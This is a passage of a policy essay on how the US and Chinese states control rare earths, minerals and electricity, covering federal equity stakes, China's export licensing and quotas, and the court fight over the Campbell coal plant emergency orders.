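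MP Materials is also building a magnet factory, the 10X Facility. The factory is planned to produce 10,000 tonnes a year from 2028, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. MP Materials says the Pentagon must ensure that defence and commercial customers buy every magnet for ten years after construction. Two banks committed $1 billion for the factory, and a $150 million Pentagon loan is meant to expand the separation of heavy rare earths.

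The Pentagon has more influence over the company than a 15% shareholder normally would, because it also lends the company money, protects it against low prices and guarantees its future sales.

### USA Rare Earth and the range from 8% to 16%

USA Rare Earth is at an earlier stage. It plans to open a mine at Round Top, Texas, by the end of 2028 and to make magnets in Stillwater, Oklahoma. In January 2026 USA Rare Earth (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the Department of Commerce, and the two sides signed definitive agreements in June. The package contains up to $277 million in federal funding and a loan of up to $1.3 billion, both tied to milestones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the company's lawyers. The loan makes up more than four-fifths of the advertised $1.6 billion.

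In return, Commerce receives 16.1 million shares and about 17.6 million warrants. Fortune (2026) took its range of 8% to 16% for the government's stake from the company's SEC filing. If 16.1 million shares are about 8% of the company, it has roughly 200 million shares. Exercising every warrant would raise the government's holding to 33.7 million of about 218 million shares, or 15.5%, which matches the upper figure allowing for rounding.

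Particle.news' *Commerce Backs USA Rare Earth With $1.6 Billion LOI, Taking Minority Stake* gives the warrants' exercise price as $17.17 a share. The government would have reason to exercise them only if the shares traded above that price, and exercising all of them would cost about $302 million. At $17.17 each, the initial 16.1 million shares are worth $276 million, almost exactly the amount of the federal funding. Commerce appears to have bought shares with money it would once have given as a grant.

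| | MP Materials | USA Rare Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Defense | Commerce |
| Federal money | $400 million in stock, $150 million loan | up to $277 million in funding, up to $1.3 billion loan |
| Government stake | about 15% after conversion and exercise | 8%, or up to 16% with warrants |
| Price floor | $110 per kilogram of NdPr | none |
| Guaranteed customers | for all magnets from the new factory | none |

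E&E News' *US to take equity stake, invest $1.6B in rare earths miner* noted that the government's deal with USA Rare Earth included no price floor or purchase agreement. The company instead raised $1.5 billion from private investors alongside the deal. Those investors and the taxpayer will lose money if the price of rare earths collapses.

### The Development Finance Corporation and Project Vault

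The Pentagon and the Commerce Department have had to adapt older powers to buy shares, but the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the federal development bank, has explicit permission to buy them. Congress raised the limit on the DFC's stake in a company to 40% and created a $5 billion fund that can reinvest its returns, according to an overview on Mondaq. It also raised the bank's overall investment ceiling from $60 billion to $205 billion.

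The 40% limit keeps the bank below a majority, so the other shareholders can outvote it if they act together, though they may rarely do so in a company with many small shareholders. The bank can also acquire shares indirectly. When it financed Serra Verde, a Brazilian rare-earth mine, in February 2026, it negotiated warrants that could become shares in USA Rare Earth once that company completes its purchase of the mine. Two federal agencies would then own parts of the same business.

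Project Vault, which the White House established in February 2026, is a stockpile that manufacturers can draw on in an emergency. The Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, is providing a $10 billion loan, and private investors are adding nearly $2 billion. Manufacturers name the materials and quantities they need and pay a fee for access, according to Investing News Network's *Pentagon's $300M Lithium Move* (2026). Companies therefore help decide what goes into the reserve, though those that cannot afford the fee may not have access to it.

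A stockpile can meet demand for a limited time during a cut-off, but it does not create a new supplier. The United States and Europe lack refineries, so they must fill their reserves largely with material that other countries have processed. China requires exporters to identify the buyer and the intended use before it approves a sale, so it can refuse shipments meant for a reserve.

### Would private mines survive without the government?

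The main argument for intervention is that lenders will not finance a new refinery if they expect a dominant supplier to undercut it. Suppose an American refinery needs $100 a kilogram to cover its costs. A dominant supplier can sell at $60 until the refinery closes, then restrict supply or raise the price again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Shareholder State* argues that Chinese producers can tolerate low or negative returns because they have subsidised finance, cheap energy and a large state-directed market at home.

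Low Chinese prices may not always be a tactic, however. Refineries cost about 50% more to run outside the dominant country, according to the IEA figures cited earlier. If the price gap reflects lasting cost differences, American producers may need support for decades, a much larger commitment than helping them through a temporary price war.

The threat of price cuts also does not by itself justify buying shares. Extra capital helps a company survive losses for longer, but a price floor prevents them. The essay accepts that equity is insufficient and recommends combining it with purchase contracts and a price "collar", under which the government guarantees a minimum price and the company returns some of its income above a maximum price. A floor without a limit leaves taxpayers exposed and weakens the company's incentive to control costs.

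The government has a better reason to buy shares when a company has a promising deposit or process but no revenue. A loan could overburden such a company, while a grant would mostly benefit its existing owners. If federal contracts and permits then make the company valuable, taxpayers have a fair claim to part of the gain, though they must also accept that some investments will fail. According to the essay, the case for equity is strongest in young technology companies, yet In-Q-Tel's Compass Fund, the main federal investor in early-stage mining technology, disbanded in early 2026.

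Resources for the Future, a research institute, argues that the recent investments lack a clear strategy. MP Materials and USA Rare Earth both intend to make rare-earth magnets, but only MP Materials has a guaranteed price. The difference could reflect the companies' circumstances, but outsiders cannot tell without a published standard.

### Who manages the portfolio, and who benefits

No single official or agency manages the government's shares. Each department holds its own under different laws and values them by different methods. In spring 2026 the Pentagon created an Economic Defense Unit to arrange deals more quickly. Its staff have the financial experience for this work, but they have not yet agreed with Congress on rules for reporting and oversight.

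The arrangement also creates conflicts of interest. Part of the government's warrant in Trilogy Metals, which has mining interests in Alaska, depends on construction of the Ambler Road to the mines, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*. The road needs federal permits, so the government stands to gain shares from a project that its own agencies must assess. A department that owns part of one magnet company may hesitate to support a better competitor, or a magnet that needs no rare earths.

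*Mining Billions in the Dark* (Parshley, Belayneh and Oboth, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, focuses on favouritism. It examines a $3 billion round of mining investments that President Trump announced in August 2026. One recipient, Strategic Bauxite, was to receive $85 million from the Pentagon in exchange for equity. It appears to have registered as a company only in December 2025, and the White House initially gave the name of an unrelated Turkish firm instead. Another federal investment went to Vulcan Elements, a magnet start-up whose backers include a venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

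The report also traces links among the officials in charge. Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, previously ran Cerberus, an investment firm with holdings in minerals. Former Cerberus employees lead both the Economic Defense Unit and the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital. These connections make independent review more important, although they do not prove that anyone steered money improperly. Officials who recruit experienced investors will often find people with business ties. The Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee shared some of the concern and warned of a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption".

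### Pure Lithium's refusal

A company can also check the government by refusing its money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sought a 51% stake in Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, in a proposal that involved $1 billion from Japan. The company refused and offered 9.9% instead, according to DeHaven (2026), in *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute.

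A 51% owner can outvote all the other shareholders combined. The demand therefore went beyond the minority stakes in MP Materials and USA Rare Earth and the 40% that Congress allows the DFC. DeHaven, a critic of the whole policy, argues that the government lacked legal authority for the deal. By his count, the Commerce Department was behind deals with 27 of the 41 companies in which the government has taken an interest.

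Pure Lithium could refuse, but DeHaven points out that refusal is harder for a company that needs a federal permit or is waiting for money the government has already promised. Lithium Americas was in that position when the Energy Department reopened its loan. In October 2025, the department cancelled a $115 million grant it had promised to American Battery Technology Company, along with hundreds of other grants. The company appealed and recovered the full amount, as Investing News Network's *ABTC Wins Back US$115M DOE Grant for Lithium Refinery* (2026) reports, but its chief executive said that very few others had succeeded.

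### What Congress and the public can learn

The public knows most about deals with companies listed on a stock exchange. Securities law requires MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, for example, to disclose the share prices, warrants and loans in their deals. Strategic Bauxite has no comparable filings. The law does not require the Office of Strategic Capital to publish the terms of its loans, according to Parshley and colleagues.

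Even a listed company's filings seldom explain why officials chose it over a rival or when the government intends to sell its stake. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that the public lacked details of the Lithium Americas agreement, even though an Energy Department official had raised concerns that the project might not attract customers. The Pentagon holds 40% of a joint venture that was to own about 10% of Korea Zinc, an indirect interest of roughly 4%. The venture's other American investors are unnamed.

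Agreements with foreign governments are even harder to examine. St. Louis (2026), testifying for Public Citizen, said that fewer than half of the administration's announced minerals memoranda were fully public. The group had received no response to its requests for the rest and had sued.

Congress has more power than the public because it can demand documents, withhold money and rewrite the agencies' authority. Several Democratic senators have asked departments to preserve records of the mining deals, but Congress has not yet required a single public register showing what the government owns, what it paid and what rights it acquired. The Commerce Department's use of money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support semiconductor manufacturing, also raises a legal question, because Congress may not have intended that money to finance mineral processing.

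### Trade, weapons and AI

Trade conflict best explains the timing of the US government's investments in minerals. The government increased them after China restricted rare-earth exports in April and October 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Military needs explain much of the choice of companies and the Pentagon's central role. American strikes on Iran later added to the pressure by drawing attention to the United States' limited capacity to make munitions.

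AI plays a smaller part in these investments. The magnets that MP Materials will make go into fighter jets, drones, electric vehicles and wind turbines, which would need them even without a boom in data centres. USA Rare Earth lists semiconductors among the industries it will supply, but it had good reason to emphasise them when applying for money from a semiconductor programme. The clearest link to AI in the August 2026 round was a conditional $1.4 billion loan to Sila Nanotechnologies for battery technology intended for AI and defence. But this was a loan to a battery maker, and the administration had begun buying mining shares more than a year earlier.

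## China: rare earths, electricity and computing under state direction

The US government bought most of its shares in mining companies after China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025. China could apply that pressure because its plants refine most of the world's rare earths and because exporters of the controlled ones need a licence from a single ministry in Beijing. China had been refining rare earths for decades before it introduced these licences.

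### How China came to dominate refining

*China's Governance of Rare Earths and its Global Implications* (Kam, 2025) reports that China began producing rare earths on an industrial scale in the 1950s and has treated them as a strategic resource ever since. Subsidies helped it overtake the United States as the largest producer in 1986. Its biggest mine, Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, also yields iron ore, so the two products share the cost of mining. Weak enforcement of environmental rules, which Kam describes as a continuing problem, probably lowered costs further, since separating rare earths produces a lot of toxic waste.

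China's refineries now also process foreign ore. China mined about 69% of the world's rare earths in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates reported in EconoTimes' *China's Estimated Rare-Earth Mine Production Was 270,000 Metric Tons in 2025* (2026), but it refines a larger share, 85% to 91% depending on the IEA estimate. In the first seven months of 2026 it imported 63,323 tonnes of rare earths and exported 34,706, according to customs data in *China's Jan-July rare-earth exports fall 10%* (2026) from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. These figures are consistent with China buying raw material and selling refined products, but the weights cover products of different purity, so the difference between them means little.

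The government also merged many producers into six state-owned groups during the 2010s. In December 2021, three companies that had each led one of the six, Aluminum Corporation of China, China Minmetals and Ganzhou Rare Earth Group, founded China Rare Earth Group with two research firms (Chu, 2026, *New joint stock rare-earth company set up in South China*). That left at most four groups. The merger did not change China's HHI score, which is calculated with the whole country as one supplier.

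Production quotas limit how much the remaining companies may mine and refine. Under rules issued in 2012, the industry ministry sent half-yearly quotas to provincial governments, which divided them among local firms. Any firm that met four conditions could apply through its province. Interim measures of August 2025 took this role away from the provinces, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Rare Earth Regulation Shifts From Decentralized Planning to Centralized Control*. Three central bodies now set an annual national ceiling and a cap for each approved company. Companies can no longer apply. The industry and natural-resources ministries draw up the list of approved companies, and no others may mine or refine rare earths. Provincial governments only receive a copy of the allocations.

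Imported ore now counts towards the quotas too. By the tenth of each month, companies must enter their product flows in a national database, and those that break the rules can lose part of their quota for the following year (Kam).

The quota has changed from a target that companies had to meet to a limit they must not exceed. The Jamestown Foundation infers that Beijing now worries less about shortage than about a glut that would weaken its bargaining position abroad. The official reasons for each year's quotas are broader and include development goals, the size of reserves, environmental protection and market demand, according to China Daily's *China issues interim rules on rare earth management* (2025). A production cap would serve any of these purposes, so the rule alone does not show which mattered most.

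### Applying for an export licence

In April 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) added seven rare earth elements to the country's export control list: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The entries cover metals, alloys, oxides and other compounds, and some magnets, including neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat. A factory in China must check whether its magnets are on the list before selling them to a foreign buyer. Neodymium and praseodymium, which the Pentagon's price guarantee for MP Materials covers, are not among the seven.

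The Chinese factory, as the exporter, then applies to the Ministry of Commerce. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) sets out this procedure for "dual-use items", meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The application includes the sales contract, a technical description or test report, and documents showing who will ultimately use the magnets and for what. The German buyer must promise not to change that use or pass the magnets to anyone else without the ministry's permission. The ministry can also ask for documents from the German government.

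Officials reviewing an export licence application consider factors including "national security and interest", the destination and the final user. They must decide within 45 working days of accepting it. An ordinary licence covers one sale of one item to one user and lasts at most a year. Exporters with a record of compliance and fairly stable customers can apply for a general licence, which allows repeated shipments for up to three years. Customs officers check the licence at the port and hold the goods while they have questions about the declaration.

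The paperwork gives Beijing some power. Officials would see from thousands of contracts and technical descriptions which foreign factories depend on which Chinese materials, and so where a restriction would hurt most. Farrell and Newman call this kind of advantage the "panopticon effect".

A delayed decision can harm a manufacturer as much as a refusal. The ministry has 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide on an application, so a factory with six weeks of magnets in stock would stand idle for three even if the ministry met that deadline. Time spent consulting experts or inspecting the buyer does not count toward the limit, and there is no limit if the application goes to the State Council, China's cabinet, or if the buyer is on the ministry's watchlist.

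A survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China shows how export licensing worked in its first months. By 9 September 2025, the ministry had approved 19 of 141 applications reported by 22 companies, according to Observador's *Empresas europeias na China alertam para entraves na exportação de terras raras* (2025). It had rejected one because of a data error, and the other 121 were still waiting. The companies blamed missing licences for seven production stoppages in August and expected 46 more in September. The sample is small, and companies in trouble had the most reason to reply. The survey also cannot show whether the ministry delayed licences deliberately or was overwhelmed by a new system. In either case, the delays forced buyers to make concessions or find other suppliers, even though the ministry rejected almost no applications.

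### From gallium to the truce

China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. Its current series of export controls began in August 2023, when it started requiring licences for gallium and germanium. It added antimony in 2024. In December of that year, China banned exports of all three to the United States, along with superhard materials, in retaliation for expanded American restrictions on chip technology. The controls of April 2025 followed President Trump's tariffs.

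On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce went much further, announcing controls on five more rare earths, refining equipment and some lithium batteries. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would also have applied Chinese law to goods made elsewhere. A foreign manufacturer would have needed Beijing's permission to export a listed part, such as a module with a rare-earth magnet, if certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the part's value. For example, $1 of Chinese dysprosium in a listed $1,000 part would have been enough. Officials would have decided case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for research on AI with potential military uses.

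Most of that notice never took effect. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October. In November China suspended the October controls for a year, as O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025) reported. China also suspended the ban on mineral exports to the United States. A year later it extended both suspensions by only two months.

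| Control | Coverage | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | licences for gallium and germanium | in force |
| December 2024 | ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; stricter checks on graphite | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | ban on dual-use exports to US military users | in force |
| April 2025 | licences for seven rare earths | in force |
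| October 2025 | five more rare earths, equipment, batteries, foreign-made goods | suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The dates come from Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Because the extensions are short, manufacturers still face the threat of restrictions. A manufacturer signing a three-year supply contract in November 2026 could count on the pause for only the first few weeks.

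### What the controls did to buyers and sellers

Gallium prices rose sharply after August 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). The rare-earth controls had wider effects, which continued after the truce. The White House said that China had promised to "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. Yet some rare earths were still "nearly unobtainable" when the US-China Business Council surveyed its members in February and March 2026. The Standard's *US business group says some critical minerals are 'nearly unobtainable' from China* (2026) reported that, of the 38 affected companies, 29% were moving to suppliers outside China and 47% were looking for such suppliers without success.

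China's total rare earth exports fell less than these accounts might suggest, dropping 10% by weight in the first seven months of 2026 from a year earlier. But the total combines scarce dysprosium with cheap, plentiful elements such as cerium, and the 2025 figure includes the first months of the controls. Drops for individual materials and countries can be much steeper. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82% in the first half of 2026, according to a report listed alongside Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

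Two of the largest Chinese rare earth producers more than doubled their profits in the first nine months of 2026, under tighter supply controls, according to The Northern Miner's *China rare earth giants more than double profits* (2026). China Rare Earth Group's listed company reported that revenue fell 12% in the first half of the year but profit rose 47%. Scarcity can evidently benefit companies that hold quotas, so they have little reason to press for looser rules.

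High prices also help China's competitors. In September 2026 Shanghai Metals Market, a price-reporting company, quoted neodymium-praseodymium oxide for export at $115 to $127 a kilogram, above the $110 that the Pentagon guarantees MP Materials. If MP Materials' contract uses a similar market price, the guarantee would cost American taxpayers nothing at those prices.

### The power grid and the computing hubs

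The Chinese state owns most of the electricity system. In 2002 the government broke its national power company into two grid companies and five large generating groups, and kept control of all seven. State Grid, the larger of the grid companies, serves more than a billion people. In most of the country, then, a data centre gets its grid connection from a company controlled by the central government.

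Power generation is less uniform, since many provinces have their own power companies and private firms own some wind and solar farms. In 2014 Beijing let the provinces approve new coal plants, and they approved so many that Beijing had to halt some of them within two years. Each province wanted the investment and jobs, whether or not the country needed the power.

The national computing programme tries to put data centres where electricity is plentiful. Planners launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in February 2022 and approved eight hubs. Four are in or near large population centres: around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and between Chengdu and Chongqing. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which have cheap land and ample coal, wind, sun or hydropower. Signals take time to travel to the coast and back, so these remote sites suit data storage and AI training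 better than services that must respond at once.

Beijing influences where computing grows by choosing the hubs, but it does not own everything inside them. State telecom companies, local governments and private firms all build data centres. Most of the leading AI developers are private, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Van de Graaf cites its January 2025 model for its low training cost. These companies must obey censorship and licensing rules, but they choose their own products and compete hard with one another.

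Local governments also compete to build computing capacity, sometimes wastefully. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese business media, that up to 80% of newly built capacity stood unused, though this was an unaudited estimate from a fast-changing market. Overbuilding can also happen when central planners misjudge demand, but accounts from that period describe local officials and investors rushing separately into the same boom. Beijing therefore controls computing less tightly than rare earths, where it names the companies that may produce and caps each one's output.

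### Did competition over AI cause the centralisation?

Most of these arrangements predate the current AI race, if that race began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. State ownership of electricity is much older. Beijing set rare-earth quotas under the 2012 rules, and it had founded China Rare Earth Group by the end of 2021. The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of China* (2020) already allowed countermeasures against any country that "abuses" export controls in ways that harm China. Even the computing programme began nine months before ChatGPT, though its planners certainly had AI in mind among other uses. Data centres account for a small share of demand for most minerals, so it is even less likely that China built its refineries for AI.

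AI helps explain when Beijing has used this control. China imposed the December 2024 ban in response to American chip restrictions, which were meant partly to slow Chinese AI. In November 2026 Washington tightened the rules on China's use of advanced AI chips in overseas data centres, and the Chinese ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China has also imposed controls over other disputes. In July 2026 it cut off dual-use exports to 14 European organisations. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026) links this to new European sanctions over Russia. Global Times' *China's rare-earth exports drop to 30,482.8 tons in H1* (2026) reports that China has also barred such exports to Japan's military, citing fears of Japanese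 rearmament.

The quota rules of August 2025 are harder to classify, because they moved decisions from the provinces to Beijing during the confrontation with Washington. The Jamestown Foundation sees national security as the main motive. Kam argues that even without a trade war, Beijing would have had domestic reasons, such as illegal mining and unstable prices, to tighten control. Rivalry with the United States probably hastened the change, but there is little sign that AI in particular did.

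### What restrains Beijing

Chinese law offers exporters little protection. An exporter refused a licence can ask for administrative reconsideration, but the outcome is final under Article 41 of the Export Control Law, so the dispute cannot go to court. The article does not mention applications that go unanswered. Officials who abuse their powers face disciplinary action by the state they work for, and the public cannot vote the ruling party out.

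The ministry publishes its control lists and customs publishes monthly trade figures, but the reasons behind individual licensing decisions are much harder to discover. According to CNA's *EU firms rethinking China operations over rare earths curbs*, a report by the European chamber called licensing "slow, unpredictable, uncoordinated" in many cases. The ministry replies that such controls are normal international practice, which is fair, because the United States also licenses sensitive exports. It also says it approves all compliant civilian applications, but this is impossible to check without a public record of applications and waiting times.

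After the United States, the European Union and Japan brought a case, the World Trade Organization ruled in 2014 against China's earlier export quotas on rare earths, and China dropped them the next year. A similar case would be less promising now, because China justifies its present licences on grounds of national security, for which trade law makes an exception, and the organisation's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019.

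Foreign governments have achieved more by bargaining. American pressure helped secure the truce, and after talks in October 2026 China and the EU announced that rare-earth exports would move faster, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026). Days later, the Chinese ministry said it hoped Europe would reciprocate by resolving licensing cases involving Chinese organisations. Trading licences in this way helps countries that have something to offer, but does less for a small manufacturer whose government has other priorities.

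Smuggling and local interests weaken Beijing's control. Kam notes that illegal mining and processing persist, and the Jamestown Foundation mentions rumours that local officials helped companies evade production limits and profit from illicit sales. This trade may supply buyers whom the ministry would have refused, but it doesn't make anyone more accountable to the public. It has also given Beijing a reason to take powers from the provinces.

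Beijing's fear of losing customers may be the most lasting restraint on its export controls. Kam suggests that Beijing has approved some exports to the United States and Europe because it recognises that harsh controls encourage rival suppliers. Several rival projects are on the way, including a recycling and refining plant in France and an expansion by the Australian producer Lynas, both due to reach commercial scale in 2027 or 2028 (Shanghai Metals Market). Even so, Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, said in June 2026 that the United States would struggle to eliminate its supply problems within three years.

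## The Campbell coal plant: federal emergency orders and the courts

Americans who object to a federal order about energy can usually challenge it in court, whereas an exporter refused a licence by China's commerce ministry cannot. A Michigan case suggests that this right has limits. In May 2025, a week before the owner of the Campbell coal plant planned to close it, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available. Three states and a group of environmental organisations sued and won, but the plant was still under a federal order in December 2026, when the court refused to reconsider its decision.

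### How Michigan decided to close the plant

The J.H. Campbell plant stands near Lake Michigan and can generate about 1,400 megawatts. Its owner, the private utility Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant as part of a strategy to save customers $600 million through 2040. The Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, examined the plan for a year in a contested proceeding with dozens of participants, according to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026). The commission approved the plan in 2022, as did the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the power grid across 15 states. Both expected the company's new and expanded power sources to more than replace Campbell's output, at lower prices and with less pollution, according to the D.C. Circuit's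 opinion in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that reviews many decisions by national agencies.

Wright's order of 23 May 2025 overrode all of this. One federal official replaced a decision that a company, a state regulator and a grid operator had made after public scrutiny. The government centralised the decision by command alone, without taking a share in the plant.

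### What section 202(c) allows

Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, states normally decide which power plants utilities may build or close, while federal regulators oversee wholesale sales and transmission between states. Section 202(c) makes an exception for emergencies. The Energy Secretary may use it in wartime, or after determining that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". The Secretary can act without a request, notice or hearing, according to the National Law Review.

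The section's 90-day limit, which Congress added in 2015, covers only orders that may conflict with environmental law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). The Secretary can renew even those orders every 90 days for as long as he considers it necessary.

A utility that breaks a pollution rule to comply with an emergency order faces no civil or criminal liability, even if a court later sets the order aside. This is fair because, unlike Pure Lithium, which could turn down the Commerce Department's money, Consumers Energy had to obey. The protection also gives a company little reason to fight an order if someone else covers its costs. Consumers Energy joined the lawsuit to defend its right to recover its costs from customers, and left others to challenge the order.

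The Energy Department once read the section narrowly. Its 1981 regulations describe an emergency as an unexpected shortage, such as one that follows a breakdown. The department said at the time that a utility could ask for help during such a shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself".

### How often the department has used the power

The National Law Review counts 21 orders between 1977 and 2024 and describes each as a response to a short-term crisis such as extreme heat, flooding or a hurricane. However, the Congressional Research Service found that successive orders let two coal units in Virginia exceed their pollution limits for 630 days, from June 2017 to March 2019, during work on a transmission facility. Campbell's seven orders will have lasted just as long if the latest runs to its end in February 2027. But the Virginia orders responded to a request, and the need for them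 would end with the construction work. MISO does not appear to have asked for the Campbell order, and the department expected the emergency there to continue "in subsequent years".

Published totals for the period since 2025 differ widely. The National Law Review counts 61 orders in two years, while Benesch counts more than 40 since May 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from the 20 orders the department issued for Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, since subtracting them from 61 leaves 41.

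Benesch counts 40 orders and extensions that delay plant retirements, which seems too many. The department has kept seven plants open past their retirement dates, and renewing each order every 90 days would have taken a little over 30 orders by late November 2026. The rest of the 40 probably include orders for heatwaves and for Puerto Rico's grid. POWER's *Winter Reliability Concerns Spur Fresh DOE Intervention for PJM, MISO* lists the first 12 orders, from May to November 2025. Only six of them kept retiring plants open, of which three were for Campbell and three for Eddystone, an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania.

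Counting each storm, heatwave or plant once, however many orders it produced, gives a more reliable comparison. On that basis, the Congressional Research Service lists 16 emergencies from 2000 to 2024 and 23 from May 2025 to the start of October 2026. In many of the recent ones, a grid operator asked for help during a heatwave, which is a traditional use of the orders. The new use was to stop planned plant retirements that the grid operators had already approved.

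### Data centres and the claim of an emergency

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He cited several reasons, including high prices, dependence on foreign suppliers and the energy needs of new technology. In a second order, in April, he told the Energy Department to identify critical power plants in regions at risk of shortage and to keep them running, using section 202(c) among other means.

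The department published its forecast in July 2025, two months after the first Campbell order. The department expected US demand to grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, including 50 gigawatts from data centres. In the scenario with less generating capacity, the grid would fall short of demand for 817 hours a year, compared with 8.1 hours now. In the scenario with more capacity, it would fall short for about 270 hours a year.

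The department cautioned that grid operators would not let demand grow so far that it endangered the system, and it described the shortfall as "unrealizable" growth in AI and data centres. The 817 hours are therefore a better indication of how much new computing the grid could not serve than of how often existing customers would lose power. Federal rules on connecting data centres address that unserved demand more directly than an order to a coal plant in Michigan does.

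Data centres probably mattered more to the department's later defence than to its original order. The first order relied on possible shortages in the summer of 2025. When the challengers asked the department to reconsider, it added that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, the same period as the July forecast. However, Grist reports that the department cited data centres' need for power when it first invoked the emergency section.

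In court, the department relied mainly on the breadth of the law. In its March 2026 brief, it argued that the statute gives it wide discretion to decide what counts as an emergency, and dismissed its opponents' proposed constraints as "nonexistent limitations", according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). The statute's wording partly supports this, since "a sudden increase in the demand" could describe the data-centre boom and "other causes" could describe almost anything. Michigan's lawyer replied that the department's reading had "no limiting principle" and would let the Secretary override any state's planning, Utility Dive reported.

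Wright also says that keeping plants such as Campbell available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives". FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available amid Midwest grid* reports that the department cites a review of the winter of 2026 by federal and industry reliability bodies. The department says that winter proved the need for plants that can generate on demand. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that the grid ever needed Campbell to avoid an emergency.

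It is difficult to prove whether Campbell prevented a blackout. The department says the plant ran regularly during periods of high demand, but MISO runs the cheaper available plants first, so Campbell may often have replaced another plant that could have met the same demand. To support its claim, the department would need to identify hours when MISO had no alternative to Campbell.

The administration also wanted to support the coal industry, and said so openly. The orders are part of a wider effort to "reinvigorate and expand" the industry, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan coal power plant, set to close more than a year ago* (2026). By mid-August 2026, Grist reports, the administration had also committed to pay companies about $4 billion to stop offshore wind projects. A government that feared only a shortage of electricity would have little reason to do that. Demand from AI made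 it easier to argue that there was an emergency, but it does not explain why the administration chose coal.

### The ruling of 11 September 2026

The three judges ruled unanimously against the department. Judge Cornelia Pillard's opinion began with the emergency power's place in the act. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to plan together through regional bodies such as MISO. Section 202(b) lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) order a plant to supply others, but only at the request of a state or a utility and after an opportunity for a hearing. The emergency power, section 202(c), comes last, and the court read it as "a narrow, last-resort backstop". The court reasoned that if the department could use it for problems that the states' ordinary planning can solve, the limits in the rest of the act would be meaningless.

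The court derived two conditions from this structure and the ordinary meaning of "emergency". The risk must require immediate action, and the department in particular must need to take it because the responsible state has not acted and will not act in time.

The harm can be years away. The court gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that might cause a serious outage in three years unless someone intervened now. That could qualify if the department had reason to believe the state would not deal with it. This partly answers the worry that an emergency power is useless if officials have to wait for an outage before using it.

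Neither of the department's reasons met the test. For the summer of 2025, it had quoted a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, but the same report found that MISO had "adequate anticipated resources" for peak demand. The department also acknowledged that MISO had secured enough capacity. The court held that a mere possibility of shortage, with no detail about how severe or likely it was or where it would occur, did not justify a federal order. FOX 2 Detroit's *Court strikes down Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* quotes the judges as saying that immediate intervention might have been appropriate if the department had "pinpointed a concrete supply issue beyond the state's competency". The five-year forecast was even further from an emergency, because states and grid operators routinely plan for such risks.

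The court also warned that the orders could discourage new supply. Forcing a plant to stay open regardless of cost holds down the price grid operators pay for generating capacity, so investors have less reason to build its replacement. If the court is right, repeated orders could worsen the shortage they are meant to prevent.

Until 2024 the department might have had a better chance, because courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now interpret such laws for themselves. The judges in this case still thought the plain meaning of section 202(c) was against the department, so they might have reached the same result under the old rule.

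The ruling set aside only the first Campbell order, which had expired in August 2025. Petitions against four later orders were still pending, and Campbell was by then operating under its sixth order. The court did not rule on the national energy emergency, and the department can still use section 202(c) in a real crisis. But the decision is a precedent for the pending petitions, and several lawsuits about other plants had been on hold until the court ruled.

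### Who pays to keep Campbell open

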